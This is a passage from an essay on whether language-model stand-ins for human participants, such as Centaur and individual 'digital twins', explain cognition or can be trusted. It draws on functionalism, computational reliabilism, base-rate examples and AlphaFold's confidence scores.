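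A psychologist who wants to know why the woman opposes the tax would learn nothing from the table that she couldn't learn from talking to the woman. Somebody put every entry in the table, including the reasons the machine prints when asked for them. No part of the table corresponds to the woman's memory or her worry about money, so the psychologist couldn't use it to study what would happen if either were different.

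### Inferring cognition from prediction

Some researchers have presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind because it predicts so many human choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, think this invites what they and others call the ascription fallacy, which is to assume that a model works as people do because it performs as they do, and then to explain its outputs with theories of human psychology.

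One argument starts from Centaur's training, which rewarded it for matching people's choices. A close match should be expected after such training, whatever process produces it, and many different internal processes can lead to the same choices. Comparisons with brain scans don't settle whether Centaur makes choices the way people do, because a model's activity could correlate with a person's when both are dealing with the same task, even if they deal with it differently.

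Da Pelo and colleagues also tested other language models on the two-step task, a standard game for studying how people learn from rewards. They gave these models a description of the game's structure but no special training on it. The models fit human choices almost as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the fine-tuning also agreed closely with brain scans. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two models are equally good, but the result weakens the idea that Centaur's fit comes from something it learned about human cognition from psychology experiments. It doesn't weaken the broader idea that language models resemble people in some way, since all the models compared could share that resemblance.

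Orr, Pirolli and colleagues, in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur could have fitted almost any data with regular patterns in it. Established theories of cognition rule out some results, such as memories of events becoming easier to recall as time passes, or people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur, which has some 7,000 adjustable parameters for every choice in its training data, could learn to predict such results as readily as real ones.

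This objection is stronger against Centaur as an explanation than as a predictor. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions that new data can prove wrong. If the predictions hold up, someone who only wants to know what people will choose need not mind that the same method could also have learned the habits of creatures unlike us. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* makes a similar distinction. It calls "interpreting alignment as explanation" a fallacy, but recommends language models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses if researchers validate the outputs against human data.

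Da Pelo and colleagues trace the fallacy to functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind that Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. Functionalists hold that a mental state, such as a belief or a fear, is defined by what causes it, what it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. On this view, it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, so a computer could in principle have beliefs. Da Pelo and colleagues describe a more radical form of functionalism, which treats matching inputs and outputs as enough to explain a mind.

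Functionalists can reply that this form has dropped the part about other mental states, which is what separates their view from behaviourism. They can agree that Block's table has no beliefs, because it has no internal states that interact in the right way. If the woman learned that a fast bus to her workplace would start next month, that one belief might change her view of the fuel tax, her plan to replace her car and her interest in a job closer to home. If the same news changed her twin's answers on all three in the same ways, a functionalist would see some evidence that a state inside the model plays the same role. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a large enough table would give the same answers. Experiments on the model's internal workings could strengthen it.

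Da Pelo and colleagues use the analogy of an aeroplane, which does fly, but by a different mechanism from a bird's, so studying aeroplanes doesn't explain how birds fly. A language model might likewise really reason about a fuel tax while revealing little about how people reason about it. The critics have a strong case against inferring a theory of the human mind from Centaur's scores, but those scores don't show whether the model reasons in some way of its own.

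The critics also accept that no model can copy its target in every respect. They quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's old joke that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Someone therefore has to decide how closely a model's internal organisation must match a person's. Test scores cannot determine this, and functionalists and their critics will decide it differently.

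### Can a reliable record justify belief?

Most people who use stand-ins want answers, not a theory of the mind. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher can be justified in believing the results of a simulation she can't inspect if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They borrow an illustration from Alvin Goldman. If a good espresso comes from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too, and the customer can expect this without knowing how the machine works. There is much less reason to expect another good cup if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

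She does need some reason to think that it is reliable, and here Durán and Formanek's view, computational reliabilism, requires more than Goldman's. They list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement among different models, a history of successes and failures with the methods used, and expert knowledge. Researchers must also be able to defend these sources. Someone who relies on a validation test, for example, should have grounds for thinking that the test itself works. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

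Nobody has equations for how a city's residents behave, so verification in the engineers' sense can show only that the software runs the neural network as intended. Validation of stand-ins has gone well for some purposes, such as predicting which message will have the larger effect in a survey experiment, and badly for others, such as predicting individuals' answers on subjects their records don't cover.

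Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second had 5 to 10% more of the population infected, and the researchers could explain why, since it left out most of the detail about who meets whom. Agreement between such different models is good evidence. Two language models trained on overlapping text are less independent, and when they disagree, usually nobody can say which assumption is responsible.

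Simulations have a short record of success, and much of it comes from models that companies have since replaced. Experts can help by rejecting results outside the range they expect. But researchers often run studies to learn something experts don't expect, and expert judgement is little help in deciding whether to believe a surprising simulated result.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, also argues that accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a system's outputs. He discusses a 2016 system by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted some 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features, with about 95% accuracy. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that the original system had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán maintains that they still had no justification for believing that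 anybody was a criminal, because the system had no connection to what is known about crime and because "criminal" is a category that depends on laws and social circumstances.

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, by which he means that it tends to produce true outputs, not just that it has done so. An algorithm can have a good record in one setting and do much worse in another, as the example shows. Suppose the system is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. About 40% of the people in the set of photographs were wanted or convicted, so 93% of those it labels criminal would be criminals. In a city where 1% of people are criminals, only about 16% of those it labels criminal would be. A twin that predicts the woman's vote from her party and age could have a similar weakness. It might do well on a sample in which most people follow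 their party, but that gives little reason to trust its prediction on a question that divides each party internally.

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek start from, raised a different worry about reliabilism. A single error can be so serious that it destroys confidence in a system, even if it hardly changes the error rate. He had in mind cases like a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspect and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

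Durán replies that one should first find out whether the error was bad luck. If independent runs under similar conditions don't repeat it, the system may still be reliable. If they do, the error is systematic, and the users' reasons for trusting the system were inadequate, mistaken or incomplete. He mentions an American system that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. The people who judged that system reliable had never considered that possibility. They could have corrected their reasons for trusting it without understanding every step of the computation.

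The reply works once somebody has noticed the error. If a twin votes for the fuel tax and the woman complains, its developers can run it again and look for the cause. But an official who checks 2% of votes will probably miss a single wrong vote, and nobody could have complained on behalf of S, the patient who left no record of her wishes.

Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that opacity extends to errors. According to *From Hallucination to Reliability*, he later argued that judging a system reliable enough for rigorous work requires knowing how and why it fails, and that people generally can't trace a neural network's errors to their source.

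*From Hallucination to Reliability* answers that the workflow as a whole has to be reliable, and that it can be even if the model inside it isn't. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, sometimes invents a compact structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. A separate part of the system is trained to predict where the errors are, and gives each region a confidence score. AlphaFold 3's developers checked these scores on proteins the model hadn't trained on. Scientists can therefore ignore low-scoring regions without knowing what went wrong inside the network.

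A poll that corrects simulated answers with a random sample of human ones is a workflow of this sort, and its reliability doesn't depend on the twins being right. A workflow for predicting a single person's vote has less to check against. AlphaFold's developers could check predictions against experimentally measured proteins and physical constraints, such as the fact that two atoms can't occupy the same space. Hardly anything rules out an opinion in the same way, and only the woman's own answer would settle what she thinks of the tax.

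Reliabilists disagree about how much a good record entitles anyone to do. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) claims only that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use outputs when acting and deliberating further. New evidence can overturn a defeasible reason, so the woman's own "no" would defeat a twin's "yes", however good the twin's record. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that assessing reliability requires considering the system's users and what is ethically at stake for them, and that responsible assessment usually takes institutions that divide the work. A council officer can't evaluate a language model herself, for example, but she can insist that someone independent of the contractor has tested it on the kind of decision she faces.
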